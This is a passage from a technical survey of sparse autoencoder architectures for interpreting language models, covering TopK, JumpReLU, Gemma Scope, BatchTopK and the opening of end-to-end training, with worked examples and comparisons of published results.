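Gao and colleagues proposed further tests of sparse autoencoders because, they argued, better reconstruction at the same sparsity is not the real goal. An infinitely large dictionary could reproduce any activation with a single latent and reveal nothing about how the model works.

The probe test checks whether an SAE has found the concepts people would expect. The team collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a person's occupation. For each task they trained a tiny classifier on each latent alone and kept the best result. TopK SAEs generally scored better than ReLU SAEs. The test takes little compute, but it assumes that researchers can guess which concepts a model uses, and the team found it quite noisy.

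OpenAI also tested how well the latents could be explained. Its earlier automated scoring could reward descriptions that were too broad. One unit responded to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and the explanation "stop" scored well even though it covers many cases where the unit does not activate. Checking for such false positives with GPT-4 would have been too expensive, so the team used a simpler program that describes each latent as a set of short word patterns. These patterns caught over 1.5 times as many of the true activations for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false positives. The team took this as a sign that TopK removes weak, spurious activations. The program can express only simple patterns, so the test gives little information about abstract latents.

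The last test removes one latent at a time and measures how many of the model's next-token predictions change. In GPT-2 small, removing a latent had an effect equivalent to changing 10–14% of the possible predictions, compared with 60% for removing one entry of the activation vector.

More latents generally improved all these scores. A larger k gave better probe results and narrower effects on predictions, but made latents harder to describe with word patterns. These gains reversed at k = 512, close to the 768 entries in GPT-2 small's activation vector, where many of the SAE's latents were active much of the time.

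### Anthropic's replication

Anthropic had a particular reason to ask whether a better curve of fidelity against L0 meant better latents. In its February 2024 update, Anthropic had described replacing the L1 penalty with

(A/B) tanh(Bf)

where A and B are constants. Near zero this has the same slope as an L1 penalty, so it pushes weak latents off. For strong latents the curve flattens and the push disappears. With A = B = 1, a latent of true strength 3 would lose about 0.005, compared with 0.5 under an L1 penalty with λ = 1. The new SAEs were better at the same L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Many more of them fired often, and the most frequent were active on over 10% of tokens. The team varied the constants and the architecture, could not fix the problem, and dropped the method.

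In June, Anthropic tested whether gated and TopK SAEs had the same fault. The team initialized the encoder and decoder with matching weights for both designs, used its own length-weighted penalty for the gated SAE, and did not use AuxK for TopK. It had spent less effort tuning the new designs than its standard SAE, so the comparison favored the standard one. Both new designs still reconstructed activations much better than the standard SAE at the same L0, and they performed similarly to each other.

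The new SAEs also had more latents that fire often:

| Run | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

At the 1% threshold, the TopK run with k = 20 had four times as many dense latents as the standard SAE, although it used about half as many latents per token. Anthropic wrote that the TopK and gated SAEs both had more dense latents than the standard one. For the gated SAE, this is true only at the lower threshold, where it had 14 times as many. At the 1% threshold, it had fewer than the standard SAE.

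To see whether the latents made sense, the team scored 100 of them by hand without knowing which run each came from. They rated each latent from 1 to 5 for consistency, meaning how well the texts that activated it fit one pattern, and also rated its complexity, from a single token up to a rich theme across varied contexts. They found no discernible difference between the runs and concluded that any difference would be slight. In a footnote, they warn that the error bars are probably too narrow, since one or two unintelligible latents can change an average a lot.

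The raters did not see the weakest activations, because Gated and TopK SAEs have distinctive patterns there that would have revealed the design. This was a sensible way to keep the raters blind, but it meant the scoring could not test OpenAI's argument that TopK helps by removing weak activations.

The team then looked directly at the most frequent latents. In an SAE with k = 20 and 256,000 latents, trained on an 18-layer model, these did not seem pathological to the team. With k = 100, it found dozens of latents active on more than one token in ten, most of them uninterpretable. It recommended a low k, which the better reconstruction makes practical. Gao and colleagues had also found some meaning in dense latents. The two densest in their GPT-2 SAEs tracked position in the text, one firing more towards the end and the other towards the beginning. They also found pairs of dense latents pointing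 in nearly opposite directions, and suspected that training had failed there.

The team also ran automated scoring on 200–250 latents from each of four runs. The gated SAE and the k = 20 TopK SAE scored as well as a standard SAE with a heavier penalty, and had much smaller reconstruction errors. The team noted that the test may have been easier for the new designs because they have fewer weak activations to predict.

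Anthropic concluded that both designs were "strong alternatives to standard SAEs with little downside risk". It was less sure that they learned better directions, since removing shrinkage could improve reconstruction without changing the dictionary. It wanted tests of whether SAEs help people debug models, steer them or trace their computations. In August, Anthropic published its own post on evaluating how interpretable latents are.

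The replication also changed the team's view of tanh. If gated and TopK SAEs also had many dense latents, and those latents were acceptable in large, sparse dictionaries, then the tanh SAEs might not have been as bad as they seemed. But the team had not settled the matter, since another part of the same June update still cited tanh as a case where better numbers had come with worse latents. The team later returned to tanh in its own training recipe.

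### Who took it up

Anthropic tested TopK in the month OpenAI published it, while the first tests of the gated SAE outside Google DeepMind came about two months after its publication. Early access may explain part of the difference, since Gao and colleagues thanked Trenton Bricken of Anthropic for feedback on an earlier version of their manuscript. The replication is not evidence that Anthropic used TopK in its working dictionaries.

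OpenAI also made TopK easy to try by releasing its training code and a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. It released a viewer for the latents of those SAEs and of its 16-million-latent GPT-4 SAE, but not the GPT-4 SAE itself.

In November 2024, five months after OpenAI's paper, *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* used only TopK, on the stated grounds that it controls sparsity more precisely than an L1 penalty. In March 2025, *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, a study of how a language model learns two languages, used TopK instead of ReLU for easier training and better reconstruction. Both teams built TopK into their own dictionaries and cited Makhzani and Frey as well as OpenAI.

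## JumpReLU sparse autoencoders, from Google DeepMind

In July 2024, a month after OpenAI published TopK, seven researchers at Google DeepMind published the JumpReLU SAE. Each latent has its own learned threshold and is active when its pre-activation exceeds it. The number of active latents can therefore vary from token to token, unlike in a TopK SAE. Training penalises the number of active latents directly, instead of using the L1 penalty that the lab's gated SAE had kept.

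### A threshold for each latent

The encoder computes a score z for each latent as in the 2023 version, and then applies this rule in place of the ReLU:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

If all four latents in the TopK example have a threshold θ of 0.5, JumpReLU keeps token A's scores of 5 and 3 and drops its 0.4 and 0.2. For token B, it keeps the 0.9 and drops the 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK with k = 2 also kept token B's 0.3, which was probably noise. JumpReLU leaves the scores it keeps unchanged, whereas a ReLU latent with the same cutoff would subtract 0.5 from each.

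The training objective has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Here ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents, so the penalty is 2λ for token A and λ for token B. A latent of strength 3 adds the same penalty as one of strength 300, which removes the cause of shrinkage. The SAE also can't reduce the penalty by rescaling its strengths and directions, as it could with L1. The team still fixed the directions' lengths at one, and later found that removing this constraint did not change the curves of fidelity against L0.

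The penalty gives the encoder and decoder matrices no training signal, so they learn only to reconstruct the input. Sparsity depends entirely on the thresholds, which are hard to train.

### Training through a jump

The two example tokens show the problem. If all the thresholds rise from 0.5 to 0.8, the same three scores stay above them, and neither the reconstruction nor L0 changes. The loss stays flat until a threshold passes 0.9, when a latent switches off and the loss jumps. Gradient training adjusts the thresholds using the slope of the loss, which here is zero almost everywhere.

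The loss averaged over all the data behaves differently. Suppose that a latent's score falls between 0.50 and 0.51 on 1% of tokens. Raising its threshold by 0.01 switches it off on those tokens, which lowers the average L0 by 0.01 and changes the average reconstruction error. Raising it by half as much affects about half as many tokens. The average loss therefore has a slope, for which Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived a formula:

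slope = (average of I at the threshold − λ) × p(θ)

I = 2θ d · (x − x̂)

Here d is the latent's direction, and the average covers the tokens whose score is exactly θ. The density p(θ) measures how common such scores are. It equals 1 in the example, where 1% of the scores lie in an interval 0.01 wide. For a token at the threshold, I is how much the squared error grows if the latent switches off, where the copy x̂ counts the latent as half on. The formula compares the average increase in error from switching the latent off with the penalty λ that this removes. If the increase is smaller than λ, the slope is negative and training raises the threshold.

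In the simplest case, a latent has the right direction and its score equals its true strength. Switching it off when its score is at the threshold θ adds θ² to the squared error, so the threshold settles where θ² = λ. With λ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5. Now suppose half of the scores near 0.5 are noise from overlapping directions, and the true strength on those tokens is zero. Switching the latent off adds 0.25 to the error on the genuine tokens and removes 0.25 on the noisy ones. The average change in error is zero, which is less than λ, so training raises the threshold and screens out more of the noise.

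In practice the SAE sees only a batch of tokens at a time, 4,096 in these experiments, and hardly any token lands exactly on a threshold. The team therefore used the tokens in a narrow window of width ε around it, an application of a statistical method called kernel density estimation. Each training step estimates the slope for a latent as follows:

1. Run the SAE with the real thresholds and compute its copies.
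2. Find the tokens on which the latent's score is within ε/2 of its threshold.
3. Compute I − λ for each of these tokens and add up the results.
4. Divide the sum by Nε, where N is the number of tokens in the batch.

Suppose λ and ε are both 0.001, and two tokens fall in the window, with I equal to 0.003 and 0.001. The sum of I − λ over these tokens is 0.002 and Nε is about 4.1, so the estimated slope is about 0.0005. Because the slope is positive, the training step lowers the threshold slightly.

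Standard training software does all this automatically if it has the right slopes, because it computes gradients by going backwards through a network and multiplying the slopes of its operations. The team replaced the useless slopes of the two operations that contain a jump. Inside the window, the slope with respect to the threshold is −1/ε for the count of active latents and −θ/ε for the JumpReLU output. Outside the window, both slopes are zero. Researchers call such a substitute, which affects only the backward computation, a straight-through estimator. The team proved that these two substitutes produce exactly the window estimate above, which gives the method a firmer basis than ProLU's made-up gradients.

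The width ε still has to be chosen carefully. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) reported in *Gemma Scope* that a wide window gives steady but biased estimates, which lead to SAEs that are sparse but less faithful than they could be. If the window is too narrow, the estimates are so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the SAE does not become sparse. The lab settled on ε = 0.001, after scaling the activation vectors so that their average squared length was 1. The shape of the window made little difference.

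The same method works with other penalties. To let researchers set L0 in advance, as they can with TopK, the team replaced the penalty with

λ(‖f‖₀ / T − 1)²

where T is the number of active latents that the researcher wants. SAEs trained with this penalty on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, ended up close to their targets. They were about as faithful as SAEs trained with the ordinary L0 penalty.

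### Where the parts came from

The name JumpReLU comes from image classification. In *JumpReLU*, Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to protect classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. In already trained networks, they replaced each ReLU with a function that also zeroes small positive signals, on the theory that those signals contain much of an attacker's perturbation. In one test, the change raised a network's accuracy on attacked images from 60.4% to 70.3% but moderately lowered its accuracy on clean ones. They used one threshold for the whole network and tuned it after training. They presented the lack of retraining as a main advantage, so they didn't need a way to learn the threshold.

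An autoencoder had used the same function five years earlier, in the zero-bias paper mentioned in replies to Taggart's ProLU post. In *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014) argued that a hidden unit both selects which directions take part and sets how much of each to use, and that a negative offset helps with the selection but distorts the amounts. DeepMind made a very similar case for gated SAEs ten years later, but blamed the L1 penalty for the distortion. Konda and colleagues set the threshold to 1 for every unit in most of their experiments and ignored the jump during training. Rajamanoharan and his colleagues cited both papers, and the 2014 one is closer to theirs in purpose.

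The training trick is also older than SAEs. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) wanted to train a network to save computation by switching off parts of itself, but on/off switches have no useful slope. They used an idea they credited to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, which they named the straight-through estimator. It treats the switch during the backward computation as if it passed its input through unchanged. They called the estimate clearly biased. It has the right sign for a single layer of units but not necessarily for several. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, it nevertheless gave the lowest test error of the methods they compared, 1.39%. DeepMind's version differs because it acts only near the threshold and because the team could say what quantity it estimates.

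The third ingredient came from the lab's own gated SAE, whose gate and magnitude share one direction. Take a single latent and write u for the activation vector's score along that direction. The gate opens when u + g > 0, and the magnitude is ρu + h, where g and h are offsets and ρ = e^r is the learned scale. Multiplying the gate condition by ρ and adding h to both sides gives

ρu + h > h − ρg

The left side is the magnitude, so the latent outputs its magnitude when that exceeds a fixed threshold, θ = h − ρg, and outputs zero otherwise. This function is a JumpReLU. For example, with ρ = 2, g = −1 and h = 0, the gate opens when u is above 1, and θ = 2. A score of u = 1.5 gives an output of 3, and a score of 0.9 gives zero. If θ is negative, the latent behaves like an ordinary ReLU.

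Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already included this proof in an appendix to the April paper, so the lab had trained JumpReLU SAEs, in the form of gated SAEs, at least three months before it published the design under that name. Only the training method was new in July. According to the July paper's statement of contributions, Rajamanoharan, who had also devised the gated SAE, had the idea of using the gradient of the average loss and estimating it with straight-through estimators.

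### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

The team compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents, each trained on 8 billion tokens of activations from Gemma 2 9B. The comparison covered the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31. Some gated SAEs used the original loss and others used Anthropic's length-weighted penalty. The TopK SAEs used OpenAI's AuxK loss to prevent dead latents.

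At the same L0, the JumpReLU SAEs consistently did less damage to the model's predictions than the gated ones, and did about as well as the TopK SAEs, often slightly better. Few JumpReLU or TopK latents died, while about 40% of the latents in the original kind of gated SAE were dead at layer 20. The researchers called JumpReLU a "mild improvement" on existing methods, which is fair, given the small differences and especially since they had trained all the competing designs themselves. They tested only one model in full. They wrote that early runs on the Pythia models gave very similar results, but they did not publish those results.

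Like TopK SAEs, JumpReLU SAEs have more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs do. These latents tend to be harder to interpret, though less so in sparser SAEs. They make up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 of 131,072 latents. With a cutoff of 1% of tokens, the pattern is less clear, and gated SAEs sometimes have more latents above the cutoff than JumpReLU SAEs do.

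The L0 penalty may be part of the reason JumpReLU produces many frequent latents. It penalizes a latent equally each time it fires, however strongly, so a latent that is strong on many tokens is penalized less under L0 than under L1. Anthropic's tanh penalty, which also stops rising for strong latents, had produced many frequent latents too. The DeepMind researchers expected that a change to the loss could reduce their number, but suspected that this might bring JumpReLU's fidelity back down towards that of gated SAEs. If so, part of JumpReLU's advantage over gated SAEs comes from its frequent latents, which people find hardest to use.

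To test interpretability, the team had five people rate 405 latents from 81 SAEs in a blind study like the earlier one on gated SAEs. The three designs received similar ratings. The team also used Google's Gemini Flash model to automatically score 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. The average correlation was slightly higher for JumpReLU SAEs than for gated SAEs, but correlations varied far more among latents within each design than the averages did between designs. An SAE with random weights scored much worse, though still above zero.

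Neither test provides much evidence about the very frequent latents. The raters saw 135 randomly chosen latents per design, and fewer than 0.06% of latents were very frequent, so most such samples would contain none. The automated test was also fairly easy, because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, though it could not see the true values while predicting.

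### What a threshold saves

Part of the team's case for JumpReLU SAEs was that they are more efficient to train than TopK or gated SAEs. A TopK SAE has to find the k highest scores for every token, which required a partial sort of 131,072 numbers in this comparison. A JumpReLU SAE instead compares each score with its own threshold. It also runs the decoder once per training step, while a gated SAE runs it twice.

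The advantage over TopK is smaller in practice than this suggests, because TopK SAEs can use an approximate sort. DeepMind trained its own TopK SAEs this way and found the approximate sort much faster than an exact one and about as accurate.

Another benefit after training is that a JumpReLU latent's threshold does not depend on the other latents, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Someone who wants to watch a single latent can therefore compute its score alone, whereas in a TopK SAE they must also compute every other score to find out whether its score is among the k highest. Researchers who train BatchTopK SAEs, a later variant of TopK, convert them to JumpReLU form for use.

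### Gemma Scope

When the team announced the design, it also invited researchers to apply for early access to the 9B SAEs and promised to release hundreds more within a few weeks. Google DeepMind announced the full collection, Gemma Scope, on 31 July 2024. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU for it because of its slight advantage in fidelity and because it allows a varying number of active latents. The main SAEs were these:

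| Gemma 2 model | Where | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | All 26 layers, three sites | 16,384 and 65,536 |
| 9B | All 42 layers, three sites | 16,384 and 131,072 |
| 27B | Residual stream, three layers | 131,072 |
| 9B, tuned to follow instructions | Residual stream, three layers | 16,384 and 131,072 |

The first two rows account for 408 SAEs, and the lab released several versions of each at different levels of sparsity, more than 2,000 in all. It also released SAEs with about a million latents at a few layers. For one layer of each of the two smaller models, it released a series of SAEs, each twice the size of the last, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, so that researchers could study what changes as a dictionary grows. The release also included a set of transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what a model layer computes instead of copying its input.

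Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope because training SAEs takes so much compute. Outside researchers had trained SAEs mostly on small models, and the largest SAEs belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had trained them on models whose weights are not public. Training Gemma Scope took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the figure as about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. The lab stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk, roughly a million times the size of English Wikipedia. Few groups outside a large company could repeat this. The licence allows anyone to use and adapt the SAEs if they give credit.

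Lieberum and his co-authors also found that SAEs trained on the base 9B model did almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained directly on that version, so people studying a chat model could often use the base set. The SAEs worked best on mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The team suspected that the SAEs' training text contained too little besides English.

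### Early use outside Google DeepMind

Neuronpedia, an outside website for browsing SAE latents, hosted an interactive demo of Gemma Scope from the day it was announced. Its developers Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom, along with Curt Tigges, helped build pages showing what each latent responds to. Javier Ferrando and Oscar Balcells Obeso were among the testers who gave feedback before the release. Outside researchers were therefore working with JumpReLU latents within weeks of the first paper. OpenAI's public TopK SAEs covered only GPT-2 small, a much older and weaker model than Gemma 2.

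Using these latents is different from adopting the design. A researcher who downloads Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU SAEs without training one, and may have chosen them because they cover every layer of a capable open model, regardless of their activation function. Citations are even weaker evidence of adoption. *Group-SAE* (2024), which proposes training one SAE for a group of layers to save compute, cites both the JumpReLU and Gemma Scope papers, but the citations alone show only that its researchers knew of them.

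There is better evidence that another lab studied the training method itself. The JumpReLU paper includes code for the estimators, and its acknowledgements thank Tom Conerly, a co-author of Anthropic's April 2024 training recipe, and Tom McGrath for finding errors in an earlier version. Anthropic later published its own JumpReLU recipe. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2, which, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), covers all sizes of the newer Gemma 3 models with SAEs and transcoders.

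## BatchTopK, a change to TopK made outside the labs

Bart Bussmann, who had no lab affiliation, posted *BatchTopK* (Bussmann, 2024) on the Alignment Forum on 20 July 2024, a month after OpenAI published TopK. It describes a version of TopK in which k is the average number of active latents per token. A BatchTopK SAE chooses its active latents for a whole batch of tokens at once, so a token that needs few latents leaves more for the others. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had said they would prefer to limit the average count, and BatchTopK was a simple way to do so.

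### One budget for the whole batch

BatchTopK changes only how a TopK SAE selects which latents stay active. For a batch of n tokens, it pools the pre-activations of every latent on every token, keeps the n × k largest, and sets the rest to zero. The encoder and decoder work the same way, and the loss still includes OpenAI's AuxK term for dead latents.

In the TopK example, token A has scores of 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.2, and token B has scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With n = 2 and k = 2, BatchTopK keeps the four largest scores across both tokens, which are 5, 3, 0.9 and 0.4. Token A therefore has three active latents and token B has one, whereas TopK would give each of them two. BatchTopK keeps token A's 0.4 instead of token B's 0.3, but the 0.4 may also be noise. Because BatchTopK always keeps n × k scores, it can move latents from easy tokens to hard ones but can't use fewer when the whole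 batch is easy.

Bussmann's example of an easy token was the marker at the start of every text sequence. The language model has not processed any text at that point, but a TopK SAE with k = 32 still activates 32 latents.

### Replacing the competition with a threshold

Pooling makes a token's latents depend on the other tokens in its batch. Suppose token B shares a batch with token C, whose scores are 6, 4, 2 and 1. The four largest scores now all belong to C, so B has no active latents, though its own scores haven't changed. This matters less in training, where each batch mixes thousands of tokens from many texts. Someone who uses the finished SAE may give it a single text, whose tokens are related, and a token's latents would then depend on how much of the text they included, which Bussmann called "a bit icky".

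His solution was to switch to a single threshold after training. To estimate it, he took the smallest score that survived in each batch and averaged it over many batches:

θ = average over batches of (smallest active score in the batch)

The smallest surviving score is 0.4 in the batch of A and B, and 1 in the batch of B and C, so θ is their average, 0.7. With this fixed threshold, token A keeps its 5 and 3, token B keeps its 0.9, and token C keeps all four scores, whatever else is in the batch. This is the JumpReLU rule with one threshold for all latents, so a trained BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE. Bussmann described Google DeepMind's version, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, as "published today!".

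When an SAE uses a threshold at test time, its average L0 only approximates k. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained SAEs with k = 20 on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. At one layer, their L0 at test time ranged from 19.4 to 22.9, depending on the dictionary size. The paper estimates a separate threshold for each latent instead of one for all latents.

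Bussmann found that the threshold worked slightly better than the batch rule it replaced. He attributed this to each batch's cutoff being a noisy estimate of the same threshold. He also applied the batch rule to an SAE trained with TopK, and TopK to an SAE trained with the batch rule. Both did poorly, so the benefit comes from training with the batch rule and not just from using it to pick latents afterwards.

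### From a forum post to a paper

Bussmann had run a single set of experiments on GPT-2 Small and wrote that the result "might definitely be a fluke" of his set-up. He did not plan to investigate much further, so he shared his code and encouraged others to check the result.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, December 2024) added a second language model and a comparison with JumpReLU. The paper lists Bussmann as independent, Patrick Leask as affiliated with Durham University, and no affiliation for Neel Nanda. The MATS programme supported the work, and the organisation AI Safety Support funded Bussmann and Leask. The project began in the MATS group that Nanda mentored, and he also co-authored the JumpReLU paper, so the work was less separate from Google DeepMind than the listed affiliations suggest.

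Kola Ayonrinde, also at MATS, reached the same selection rule by a different argument. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) described sparsity as a budget of M matches between tokens and latents. If the largest scores contribute most to the reconstruction, the best choice is to keep the M largest scores wherever they occur. He called this Mutual Choice, and described BatchTopK as concurrent and "closely analogous" work. His paper appeared in November, four months after Bussmann's post.

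Ayonrinde's second design, Feature Choice, gives each latent a set number of tokens instead of giving each token a set number of latents. Every latent then fires in every batch, and he reported no dead latents. He objected that BatchTopK does not help latents that are alive but fire too rarely to train well.

### Results against TopK and JumpReLU

Bussmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using one billion tokens of web text. They set k to 16, 32 and 64. The dictionaries had 3,072 to 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small and 16,384 on Gemma. JumpReLU SAEs have no k, so the team adjusted the sparsity penalty to bring L0 close to the same three values.

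| Model | Compared with | Reconstruction error | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | TopK | BatchTopK better at every k | BatchTopK better at every k |
| GPT-2 Small | JumpReLU | BatchTopK better at every k | BatchTopK better at every k |
| Gemma 2 2B | TopK | BatchTopK better at every k | BatchTopK better at every k |
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | BatchTopK better at every k | BatchTopK better only at k = 16 |

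BatchTopK's advantage over TopK is consistent across the values of k. The team also reports a clear win across dictionary sizes on GPT-2 Small, though in a figure caption it writes only that BatchTopK "largely" did better. On Gemma, BatchTopK copied the activations more accurately than JumpReLU, but at k = 32 and 64 its errors increased the language model's loss more. The loss increase is the better guide to what the language model uses, so JumpReLU is arguably the better design at those settings. The BatchTopK team also trained all the rival SAEs itself, with one published penalty setting for each JumpReLU result.

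The team confirmed that the number of active latents varied widely, from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few were the markers that open each sequence, but these can't explain much of the improvement. The sequences were 128 tokens long, so even if an SAE with k = 32 used no latents on the marker, it would free only about a quarter of a latent for each of the other 127 tokens. If the improvement comes from varying the count, most of it must come from differences among ordinary tokens.

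Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret BatchTopK latents, but expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the designs are so similar.

They also argued that BatchTopK is more convenient than JumpReLU because researchers can choose the average L0 directly. But researchers can also train JumpReLU SAEs to a target L0. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, the JumpReLU SAEs have target L0s of 80 and 160, matching the k values of the BatchTopK SAEs.

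Later comparisons broadly agree with the December paper. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAE designs, BatchTopK came first when L0 was below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs. Between 100 and 500, the differences among most designs were much smaller. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data with known answers, BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally on reconstruction and latent quality.

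### Choosing k badly, and other problems

Being able to set k easily is useful only if researchers know what it should be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested the effect of k on artificial data with five concepts, two of them active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 recovered the concepts perfectly. The researchers then started another SAE from the correct solution but set k to 1.8, which is possible because k is an average. Training moved it away from that solution, and its latents began to mix concepts that tended to occur together.

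In a test with 50 concepts, 11 of them active on average, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, while an SAE built from the correct directions had an error of 4.88. The wrong dictionary therefore looks better on the usual curve of fidelity against L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, BatchTopK SAEs were most useful for classification tasks at an L0 of about 200, much higher than any value of k in the December paper.

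JumpReLU gave some protection against this mistake. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained it on the artificial data with a later recipe from Anthropic, many different penalty settings led to nearly the correct L0. On Gemma, JumpReLU also did much better than BatchTopK on classification tasks at high L0. They suspect that separate thresholds for each latent help here, because a single cutoff can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

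*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) criticizes the pooled competition as an "activation lottery", in which latents that fire rarely but very strongly take places from latents that fire moderately and often. Token C took places from token B in this way in the example above. The paper proposes restricting the competition to a smaller pool of candidate latents chosen beforehand.

BatchTopK does not solve feature absorption either, although it has no L1 penalty. In a test in *A is for Absorption*, an SAE with k = 2 learned 12 artificial concepts, one of which was a more specific case of another. The general latent still stopped firing where the specific one fired. A fixed budget of active latents encourages this because representing both concepts with one latent lets another latent fire.

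### Who uses it

Researchers outside the large labs have widely adopted BatchTopK, often in fields far from language. Several say it makes sparsity easier to control. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose it for most of their artificial experiments because it "enables direct control of L0". *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding the kinds of text that one language model handles better than another, uses it to set the average L0 directly instead of through an L1 penalty. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies it to a model that proposes molecules, and notes that there is no L1 coefficient to tune.

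Minder and Dumas had a stronger technical reason. They studied crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that learn one dictionary for two models and give each latent a separate direction in each model. Researchers use them to find concepts a model acquired in chat training. If a latent's direction in the original model has zero length, the concept appears to be new. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed that an L1 penalty can make an existing concept look new. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the original. With λ = 1, the penalty subtracts 0.5 from each, stopping at zero, so the concept seems to exist only in the chat model.

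They trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, both with an L0 of 100. In the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 latents appeared unique to the chat model, but many of these also helped explain the original model's activations. The BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided this problem and found more latents that were truly specific to the chat model. Nanda was a co-author, so this was not a fully independent adoption, but it is one of the clearest cases of BatchTopK changing a scientific conclusion.

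Goodfire, an interpretability company, used BatchTopK on a later layer of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, the team was at first worried about latents that fire very often, and switched to BatchTopK after seeing no such latents in training. The *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed* SAE is public. Biologists have also built the design into tools for proteins. *G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins* describes BatchTopK SAEs with 10,240 latents on a protein language model. Yu and Olson (2026), in *VFUSE*, looked for signs of hazardous designs inside two protein models, using SAEs that combine BatchTopK with Matryoshka training. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced that training method with BatchTopK built in.

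By 2026, researchers were also building new designs on BatchTopK and using it as a baseline. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to select latents on each token, then let each latent's strength fade over the following tokens. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compares it with ReLU and TopK SAEs on DINOv3, a vision model. The BatchTopK baselines in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) have target L0s of 400 to 800, more than six times the highest k that Bussmann and colleagues tried.

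## End-to-end training, from Apollo Research

In May 2024, a month after Google DeepMind published the gated SAE, four researchers proposed end-to-end training, which changes the SAE's objective but not its architecture. An ordinary SAE learns to copy a language model's activation vectors, whereas an end-to-end SAE learns to produce vectors that lead the model to the same predictions as the originals.

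Dan Braun, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and Lee Sharkey worked at Apollo Research. Jordan Taylor listed MATS and the University of Queensland as affiliations. Sharkey had the idea and designed most of the experiments. He and Braun had co-written Conjecture's December 2022 post.

### What reconstruction error misses

Suppose an activation vector contains a component of strength 10 that later layers ignore, and a component of strength 1 that decides the next token. An SAE that can use only one latent has a squared error of 1 if it keeps the first component and 100 if it keeps the second. Ordinary training therefore keeps the first and discards the one that decides the next token.

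Braun and colleagues pointed out that this wouldn't matter if activations were built from a small, fixed set of directions, because the SAE would find them all. But larger dictionaries tend to split a latent into several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. At the extreme, an SAE could give every data point its own latent. A dictionary of limited size may therefore use many of its latents for distinctions that improve its copy of the activations but make no difference to the model.

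A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported a clear mismatch of this kind in GPT-2 Small. At most layers, the activation vector for a text's first token is more than ten times as long as the others. Their SAEs reconstructed it with low relative error, but substituting the reconstructions harmed predictions more at that position than elsewhere. Across layers, they found no clear relation between reconstruction error and the increase in loss.

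### Training on the model's predictions

End-to-end training works as follows:

1. Run the language model on a text and record its predictions, y.
2. Run it again, but at the chosen layer replace the activation vector x with the SAE's output x̂.
3. Run the remaining layers on x̂ to get new predictions, ŷ.
4. Compare ŷ with y, and adjust the SAE to bring them closer. The language model's own parameters stay frozen.

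At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. If p is a token's original probability and q is its probability with the SAE in place, the usual form is

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

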